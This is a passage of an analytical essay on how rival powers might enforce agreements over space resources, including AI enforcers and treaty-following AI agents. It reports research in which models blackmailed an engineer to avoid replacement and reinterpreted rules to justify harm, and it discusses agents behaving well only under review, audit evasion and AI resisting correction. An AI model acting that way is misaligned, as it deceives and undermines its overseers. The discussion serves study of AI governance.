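a year, and the agreement would have only a 27% chance of lasting twenty years in good condition. The authors also doubt that anyone will sign it. Friedman cites estimates of 3–15% from individual authors, while the 80,000 Hours interview gives 5–20% for Plan A or something like it.

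These are only judgements, but they come from people who want the plan to succeed. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose writer contributed to the scenario, the planners took the history of arms control as a warning. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left, and even the longer-lived American and Russian limits have expired. The planners also calculated that a country that hid 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage from it. They therefore designed their own deal to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. After that, AI systems that people had good reason to trust would take over the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons.

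A deal like this couldn't by itself uphold a limit on space claims meant to last for centuries, but it could keep the two sides roughly level until they built something more durable.

A deal may be worth making even if it will probably fail. Forethought points out that if the terms are attractive enough, both sides can accept some chance of collapse. This holds only if a collapse leaves them no worse off than if they had never signed. The new chips could leave them worse off, which is why Plan A depends so heavily on being able to destroy them.

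### Machines that carry out the threat

Retaliation is often a poor choice once the threat of it has failed to deter a breach. If China had already taken the best asteroids, the United States might gain nothing by starting a ruinous conflict over them, and China would know this in advance. Forethought suggests handing the decision to AI systems that would retaliate even if their government no longer wanted to.

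The Soviet Union built a crude version of this in the 1980s. Its system, known in the West as Dead Hand, was supposed to ensure a nuclear counterattack even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. An AI system could match its response to the offence, for example by withdrawing a small share of an actor's mining rights if it opened a small illegal mine.

A machine that nobody can stop will also act on its mistakes. Suppose each side's system has a 1% chance per year of retaliating against an imaginary breach. Over twenty years, the chance that at least one of the two does so is

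$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$$

The designers could add a delay or let a human cancel the response, but either gives the violator a chance to escape punishment through persuasion or threats. Small, reversible penalties would make mistakes easier to survive but would do less to deter a large breach.

A country could instead install AI-controlled systems that would damage its own economy if it broke the deal, and let its rival inspect them. The damage would have to exceed what the country could gain by cheating, which under an even split could be half of everything.

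Forethought objects that the rival would have to check the device as well as the country. An AI system might pass every inspection and still fail to act when its own side cheated. The winner would also physically control the machinery and have much better AI than its designers had. Letting the rival hold the means of punishment, as in Plan A, would be safer, but few governments would willingly allow it.

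### A joint enforcer

The two countries could instead create a third force to protect the deal. Forethought imagines an impartial military, strong enough to deter either country and controlled by AI systems that both had helped design. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* similarly suggests a superintelligence with limited powers as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China.

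Governments have tried before to give international bodies the power to enforce rules. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, with penalties that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The UN Charter also called for countries to make forces available to the Security Council under special agreements, but no country ever concluded one.

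Forethought notes that, historically, a world police force strong enough to be credible would have been the greatest prize for anyone who could capture it. It hopes that AI could remove the danger of capture, because the parties could design the enforcer's motives together, verify them and make them tamper-proof. Nobody can yet do this reliably for an advanced AI system.

The enforcer would also have to be strong enough to help punish a breach by the stronger state, but weak enough for the two states to remove it if it goes wrong. Suppose, for simplicity, that allies' strengths add up and the stronger side always wins. Then the enforcer and the weaker state must together outmatch the stronger state, and the two states must together outmatch the enforcer.

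| Strength of the stronger state | Strength of the weaker state | Enforcer must be stronger than | Enforcer must be weaker than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9,999 | 10,001 |

When the two states are equal, even a small enforcer can tip the balance, and a fairly large one can still be removed. In the last row, the enforcer would have to be almost exactly as strong as the winner. An enforcer that protected a very weak party would in practice have to be a new superpower, which the weaker party could do little to control.

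Some designs divide the power to enforce. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes concentrating most advanced computing in a few secure facilities under an international body, which could cut off access to it. States would keep collective off-switches and could intervene alone in extreme cases, so that neither the body nor any one country could easily become a tyrant. This would let more parties stop an abuse, but it would also create more ways to paralyse the system.

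### Becoming hard to separate

Mutual dependence might make a breach unattractive even without an enforcer. Forethought suggests that rivals merge functions they now duplicate, so that each comes to need the other. Its model is the European Union, whose members gradually merged their trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make another war less likely. Forethought also cites a proposal by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib for the major powers to develop the most advanced AI jointly.

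The International Space Station shows that mutual dependence can work between unfriendly countries. The American segment supplies much of the Russian segment's electricity, while Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit. The two countries kept operating it together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But American spacecraft have since raised the station's orbit too, so the United States now depends less on the Russian engines.

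AI could make such replacement much faster. A country that relied on its partner for chips or engines might use AI to design its own within months. Merging would probably last longer if neither side could copy what the other contributed, but little seems likely to stay that hard to copy after the AI transition. The European Union also took decades to develop, and Britain still left.

Joint AI development might be the most useful kind of merger, because it would prevent either side from having a separate, more advanced system. But it would require the most trust, and a partner could still copy the system and develop it alone.

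### Why distance defeats punishment

Plan A leaves the division of space until after superintelligence arrives. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team moved this part from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement because it feared that discussing how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

In the epilogue, people receive sellable claims to space resources. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that people who were rich before the AI transition would buy up other people's galaxies. The supplement also considers releasing the resources slowly, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% after a millennium. This might help with enforcement, since a party that broke the rules early could lose its share of later releases. But somebody would still have to keep that party away from the unreleased resources.

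Stopping or punishing a breach would be very hard outside the Solar System. If settlers at the nearest other star broke an agreement, the news would take 4.2 years to reach Earth, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 42 years to arrive. By then the settlers would have had 46 years to prepare, with a whole star's energy to use. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, the fleet would probably lose.

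The delays between galaxies would run to millions of years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) adds that each galaxy might prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. Even ordinary trade would be difficult, because someone on Earth could keep a bargain with a partner in the Andromeda galaxy for two million years before finding out that the partner had cheated from the start.

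Some breaches would also be too serious for punishment afterwards to be enough. Forethought's examples are a wasteful race to claim every star, the creation of suffering on an enormous scale, and experiments that might destroy the universe, if physics allows it. Even if each of 100 billion star systems had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a breach, about 100,000 would.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

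Forethought's answer, taken from the Plan A supplement, is to send an enforcer with every probe that leaves the Solar System. The enforcer would be a superintelligent AI, called a nightwatchman after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. It would keep a decisive strategic advantage over the colony that the probe founded, and use that advantage to enforce a short code, with rules against seizing other people's resources, creating astronomical suffering and endangering the universe. Otherwise the colonists could govern themselves as they liked.

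The nightwatchman would monitor large industry and the creation of new superintelligent systems, so that nobody could become strong enough to disable it. It would let a new probe leave only if the probe carried its own nightwatchman and obeyed any limits on racing. Colonists could also ask it to enforce contracts with people in other star systems. Legitimate authorities could send it new rules, although an update from Earth would take years to reach even the nearest colony.

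Forethought describes three serious drawbacks of the code. It would be a form of lock-in, meaning that it would largely settle some feature of the long-term future. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could stop moral and social progress everywhere, while people would find ways around one that was too narrow or too easy to change, or rewrite it for their own purposes.

Identical nightwatchmen might also share a fault. Suppose any design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all of them are affected. With 100 different designs spread evenly among the colonies, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to

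$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

but each flaw affects only 1% of colonies. Variety is therefore better if a rogue colony can harm only itself. It is worse if one rogue colony could destroy everything.

A nightwatchman might also have to watch every large factory in its star system and check how people used their computers. Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with such power, and would probably oppose the proposal unless engineers could give strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow code. It suggests the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once people had settled every star within reach and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another.

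The proposal also depends on someone being able to stop a probe that leaves without a nightwatchman. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage in the Solar System could launch one, and a pursuer travelling at the same speed would never catch it. So nightwatchmen could preserve an agreement among distant colonies only if its supporters had already enforced it within the Solar System.

### Before anyone pulls ahead

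Nearly all of these devices would have to be in place before either side had a decisive lead. A winner would have no reason to lock its own chips, and a joint enforcer gets harder to build as the gap grows. There could be little time to act. Finke notes that the fastest-built data centre for the most advanced AI took about four months, far less time than governments usually need to negotiate an inspection, and a joint army would take longer still.

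The side ahead may already be reluctant to make a deal. Finke puts American AI about seven months ahead of China's. Plan A would let Chinese companies catch up, and Friedman thinks this would make it unacceptable in Washington, while China would reject a deal that preserved the American lead. Replying to the forum post, Plan A's author concedes that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal. The best time to agree may therefore be while both sides are unsure who is ahead, or while the leader fears losing control of its own AI more than it fears its rival.

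Installing the devices early is also risky, because nobody will have tested them. Forethought suspects that leaders may find them too strange to rely on. It also wants people to think carefully before they settle the nightwatchmen's code, which could mean delaying interstellar probes until technology is close to its limits. An early agreement could allow for this by banning such launches for now and leaving the code until later. But somebody would have to enforce the ban, which is feasible only while more than one country can still stop a launch.

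## Could the promise be built into the AI systems that do the work?

The promise could perhaps be built into AI systems, but only if engineers can train them to dependably refuse to break an agreement, and the owner can't retrain or replace them without others noticing. Engineers can't yet train systems this dependable, and secret changes get harder to prevent as the owner grows more powerful. Such systems would be useful because they would restrain the owner themselves. If the owner sent a fleet to the asteroid belt in breach of the agreement, nobody would need to intercept it, because the AI systems flying it would refuse to go.

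### Why obedient AI would weaken promises

Governments and companies act through agents, and until now those agents have been people. Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the Windfall Clause, argues that AI agents could make early agreements, including those on settling space, much harder to trust. If these agents will do anything that serves their owner, legal or not, nobody can rely on an owner's promise today about how it will act after the AI transition.

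In his example, two leading AI companies consider splitting their future profits so that neither has to cut corners on safety. One company's AI could create a second AI that earns money elsewhere and pays the company's shareholders directly. The profits would never pass through the company, so its partner would struggle to claim a share even after discovering the scheme. A partner that foresaw this wouldn't sign the agreement. In space, an AI could similarly run mines through companies that nobody could trace to their real owner.

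*Treaty-Following AI*, a 2025 article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI agents might break treaties more readily than officials do. An AI agent that cares only about its government's interests isn't held back by conscience or by fear of losing its career, going to prison or facing foreign sanctions. It is also less likely than an official to talk to a journalist. If it did break a treaty, other governments couldn't easily tell whether ministers had ordered the breach or the AI had acted on its own to help them. They might assume ministers had ordered it, so even an honest government would have trouble proving its good faith.

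Training AI systems to refuse illegal orders could partly replace the check provided by soldiers, officials and engineers who might have refused them. The AI systems' response would also be more uniform than that of people deciding individually, because a million copies of one system may all refuse or all comply.

### From following the law to following a treaty

O'Keefe's remedy is law-following AI, agents that obey their owner but refuse illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*) prefer law to a moral code chosen by the developer because elected legislatures make laws and courts can settle what the laws mean. They think training agents to follow the law matters most for AI agents that work for governments. Immunity and pardons already make it hard to punish officials after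 they break the law, and an AI system doesn't fear punishment.

The two companies in O'Keefe's example could promise that all their advanced agents would follow the law and treat the deal as binding, and let a neutral inspector check that they do. O'Keefe would also bar either company from using AI lawyers against the other unless both had them, and would interpret any unclear term in the way that restrains the AI more.

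AI agents that follow domestic law wouldn't be enough to uphold a space agreement, at least in the United States. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, so if it allowed mining that the treaty banned, the agents would obey the statute and start mining. Countries that give treaties domestic effect through legislation would also have to choose whether their agents follow the treaty or the legislation. The agents would have to follow the treaty to hold a country to its promise after its legislators change their minds.

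### How an agent would handle an illegal order

A treaty-following AI agent follows its government's instructions unless they would breach a designated treaty. The states involved first agree on the text and on which agents it covers. Each state then trains its agents to check their orders against the text, and gives the others a way to confirm this. The treaty constrains the agents through their training, without making them parties to it.

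Under this design, an agent checks whether an action is lawful without considering the penalties its government would face for a breach. This matters because an agent that only weighed penalties would offer no protection against a state too strong to punish.

Suppose two states agree that neither will mine more than 10 million tonnes a year from the asteroid belt. By November one of them has mined 9.6 million tonnes, and an official orders its agents to mine another million by the end of the year. In the procedure that *Treaty-Following AI* sketches, the agent in charge would:

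1. look for treaty problems in the order and in its own plan, and notice that the total would reach 10.6 million tonnes
2. find the clause that sets the limit and work through what it could plausibly mean
3. consult other international law, or the rulings of the treaty's own tribunal, if the clause is unclear
4. estimate the chance that the plan is a breach and compare it with the level of legal risk that the treaty allows
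5. refuse if the chance is too high, and perhaps suggest mining 400,000 tonnes now and the rest in January.

The official might then describe the extra rock as building material and order the agent to "move" it. The agent would have to consider what the limit is for. If the limit exists to keep either state from getting ahead of the other, and the rock will end up in a state factory, the agent might put the chance of a breach at 60% and refuse again. If the tribunal has already ruled that states may pile loose rock around a base as shielding, and the official plans to use the rock only for that, the agent might put the chance at 1% and go ahead.

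The permitted risk of a breach would need to be set carefully. Even with a 5% limit, agents that approved a thousand orders at exactly that level would commit about 50 breaches. But agents that checked every action exhaustively might be too slow and expensive to use. They could save time by looking up how other agents had decided similar cases.

A cleverer official might split the order among ten teams and tell each to mine 100,000 tonnes. Each team could conclude that its own part was legal, although together they would break the limit. Requiring every agent to check a shared record of all mining before it dug would prevent this.

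If all this failed, the official could hire a private company whose machines had no such training. *Treaty-Following AI* deals mainly with agents that governments deploy, but it suggests that a treaty could require member governments to impose the same rules on companies, or hold those governments responsible for every agent operating from their territory. A space agreement would need a similar provision, because private companies own the most important American rockets.

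An agent would also have to know when the treaty had stopped applying. The Outer Space Treaty lets a state withdraw with one year's notice. Under a similar clause, treaty-following agents would make their government wait out the year before claiming the Moon, but would presumably help it do so afterward. A dominant state could otherwise ignore a ten-year notice period, but the period would constrain it much more if its own AI agents observed it.

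Strict obedience could also make the agreement harder to reach. O'Keefe and colleagues note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Governments may sign treaties partly because they expect some leeway in how they comply, and they might demand weaker terms if machines would apply every word.

### Can AI read a treaty properly?

AI systems' legal skill is probably not the main obstacle. In 2025 researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a leading contest for students of international law, and judges gave them average to superior marks. The judges found the arguments clear and well organised but weaker in legal analysis. O'Keefe and colleagues report that an OpenAI model earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, but a later one earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. AI systems have improved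 greatly since then.

It is hard to know whether an AI system's stated reasons are its real ones. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked chatbots about customary international law. The chatbots correctly described how a lawyer should identify a custom, but hadn't used that method to reach their own answers. AI systems also tend to agree with their users, so a government's AI agent might adopt a strained reading of a rule that suits the government. Training that punishes an AI for writing down bad reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning rather than abandon it.

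One reply is that nobody can read a human judge's mind either. The parties could test each other's agents on thousands of invented disputes until both were satisfied with the answers, even without knowing how the agents reached them. The tests would be reassuring only if the agents behaved the same way outside them.

The parties would also have to decide whose interpretation the agents should follow. Under the Vienna Convention, a reader starts from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in context and in light of its purpose, and also considers how the parties have applied it since. This may leave several defensible readings, and *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that governments would probably want their agents to choose the one that favours their own side, as government lawyers do. The dispute over whether Article II of the Outer Space Treaty permits mining would therefore continue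 among agents trained on the treaty. An early agreement written for AI agents could define mining precisely and set up a tribunal to rule on hypothetical cases.

A state could also tamper with the evidence. A network of pro-Russian websites has published as many as 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence what chatbots learn, and in tests leading chatbots repeated its false stories about a third of the time. Someone could use the same method to spread a false record of how states had applied a space treaty. Agents could protect themselves by relying only on an authenticated archive, provided both sides trusted whoever kept it.

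International law is unclear about who is responsible if an AI agent breaks the treaty anyway. An agent trying to please its government might exploit this by reasoning that treaties bind only states, and that the limit doesn't apply to it because it is neither a state nor an official. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that existing rules can cover such agents, since the state supplies their computing power, instructs them and can switch them off. A clause that treated the conduct of every AI agent under a party's control as the party's own would be simpler and leave less to argue about.

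### An AI whose goal is to enforce the treaty

Treaty-following agents only refuse to take part in a breach. A more ambitious proposal is to give AI systems the goal of preventing breaches. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems around a compromise between their interests, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

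Building the promise into the AI systems would directly address the commitment problem, which arises because a rising state will later be free to take more than it promised. If its army consisted of machines that would fight to uphold the agreed shares, the state could no longer do that.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how one dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely. It would train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would either let that system run the country, or design every military and police AI to obey the constitution and accept the system's rulings in a dispute. Storing copies of the system in many places would protect it from accident and attack. Since the system might change as it learned, its operators could also reload the original and ask it whether newer versions were still faithful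 to the constitution.

Two countries could protect a treaty in much the same way, but they would have to verify that all the military and police AI on both sides was loyal to it. Even a small exception could leave the treaty unprotected. If 1% of one country's robots were exempt and could double their number every month, they would outnumber the other 99% in under seven months unless somebody stopped them. MacAskill thinks the necessary checks are possible in principle, given future progress in reading an AI system's goals from its internal workings.

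*AGI and Lock-in* goes further into how to stop the goals from drifting. For an important decision, the enforcers could start several fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently and let them vote. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of getting the answer wrong, the chance that at least two out of three did so would be

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.03\%$$

Voting removes random errors like these, but it does nothing about a flaw that was in the original, because every copy would share it.

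Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They assume that the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, has been solved. They believe a fairly simple solution would be enough, because the enforcer would need only roughly human abilities and could misjudge borderline cases as long as it stopped flagrant violations. Under a space treaty, it would have to catch the seizure of an asteroid belt, but it could occasionally miscount a few tonnes of ice.

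They don't claim that any of this would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, and a delay would be a serious problem for an early agreement. One side might pull far ahead while engineers were still learning how to build a trustworthy enforcer, and it would then have little reason to install one. A partial answer is to start with a more modest enforcer. If both sides trusted it to work for twenty years, it could keep either from pulling far ahead while they built a better one.

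### What developers can write, and rewrite

AI companies already train their systems on written principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a 20,000-word document that helps to shape Claude's behaviour during training (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, *Scaling Laws*, 2026). OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. A developer can thus state limits in ordinary language and train a system to apply them to new situations, which is roughly what treaty-following AI would need.

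Both companies also rewrote their principles in 2026. Claude's earlier constitution concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), while the new one relies more on explanation and judgement. In October OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. The Spec is now based on faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

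Both changes had sensible reasons, but neither company needed a rival's consent to make them. The word "constitution" can mislead. As Lawfare explains, Anthropic uses it partly to mean what constitutes Claude, so the document describes Claude's character as well as setting limits. The document protects outsiders only as long as Anthropic keeps it. A limit on space activity in such a document would need a rule preventing any single company or government from removing it.

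### Do trained limits hold?

Commitments trained into an AI system sometimes hold in situations very unlike the training, but not reliably enough for a treaty to depend on them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what stops a model from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system learns that a company is about to replace it and finds that it could blackmail the engineer responsible.

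Training a model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the AI behaved well, cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient training examples, which looked quite different from the test, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These examples worked as well as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times as large, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment.

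Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in others the benefits lasted through later training. They caution that their tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would still take catastrophic action on its own.

A model trained on situations close to a test can do well on that test and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail there. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models.

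Teaching agents to follow a treaty by drilling them on examples of illegal mining might therefore produce excellent test results but change little else about their behavior. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found something similar with smaller models. Some models that had learned only a list of rules reinterpreted them to justify harmful acts. In one model, explaining the purpose of each rule reduced the rate of such reasoning from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules reduced it only to 12%.

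This complicates a suggestion in *Treaty-Following AI* that states could write much longer treaties because AI agents can read them quickly. The extra pages might help more if they explained what the limits were for. That could be awkward to negotiate, because governments sometimes agree on a rule only by staying vague about its purpose.

Even a low rate of failure might be too high. Suppose a treaty-following agent wrongly gave in to 1% of forbidden orders, and an official could reword an order 50 times. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

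$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

An agent that remembered earlier attempts and reported them to the other party would be much harder to wear down, but few governments would want to own one.

### The owner can change the machines

A government can retrain its agents if it dislikes their refusals. The advice that Kutasov and colleagues used so successfully came to about 3 million tokens, perhaps 25 novels' worth of text. If so little training can instil a limit, a similar amount might remove one. The government could also keep a copy of the system from before its treaty training.

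The agents might make it harder for a country to replace them with AI that ignores the treaty. If AI systems did 99% of the country's AI research and refused to help build such successors, people would have to do the work with a hundredth of the usual research effort. *Treaty-Following AI* considers requiring such systems to build every new generation to follow the treaty. But they would need so much access and authority that most governments would probably object, and they would be dangerous if their goals were faulty.

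This also conflicts with what safety researchers currently want. Kutasov and colleagues print a sample response in which the retrained model accepts its own deletion because the company's leaders have legitimately approved it. An AI that resists its owner's attempts to change it would be better at keeping a promise, but much harder to correct if it had learned the wrong thing.

A compromise would be to keep the agents correctable but let engineers change them only with both governments' approval. This lock would work while each side could still check the other's machines and respond to cheating. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could build new machines without the lock, unless the existing ones were numerous and determined enough to enforce the treaty themselves.

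Other states must also be able to tell which system is running. The methods for checking computations could help with this, and so could random audits. Suppose every agent had to connect to a server that both sides trusted, and the server reviewed 1% of the agents' legal decisions. A state whose agents made 500 illegal decisions would have only a

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$$

chance of escaping review entirely. But the server could review only the agents that connected to it. A hidden data centre running an untrained copy would never appear in the audit, and a sufficiently capable agent might give honest answers only when it suspected a review.

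None of this helps against an AI system that has escaped human control with goals of its own, which is the powerful actor some people fear most. Such a system might understand the treaty perfectly and pretend to follow it until it no longer had to. Treaty-following AI could restrain governments and companies, but the idea assumes that the alignment problem is largely solved. Making AI follow treaties and keeping it under control are still overlapping problems, because engineers who could reliably make an AI system respect a mining limit against its owner's wishes would have learned a good deal about controlling AI systems in general.

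### If it works too well

An AI-enforced treaty might also work but lock in a bad rule. For example, the United States and China might split the Solar System equally and have their AI systems enforce the split forever. Those two countries have about a fifth of the world's people, so the other four-fifths would have no share unless the treaty gave them one.

Building a bad rule into AI systems could make it harder to question as well as harder to break. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution determined to avoid drift could stop its systems from considering any argument that might change their minds. It could even halt progress in philosophy. If people later discovered that AI systems deserved a share of space, or that some places should stay untouched, the systems enforcing the rule might be under instructions not to consider their arguments.

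Some stability can keep a future ruler from imposing something worse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore see merit in institutions that resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A space treaty could require its enforcers to accept an amendment if enough countries voted for it, or its limits could expire unless the parties renewed them.

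But a dominant state could use the same route. If half the world's governments could amend the treaty, that state might bribe or threaten half of them. If every government had to agree, a single government could keep a bad rule in place forever. The designers could at least make it easier to give more people a share than to take a share away.
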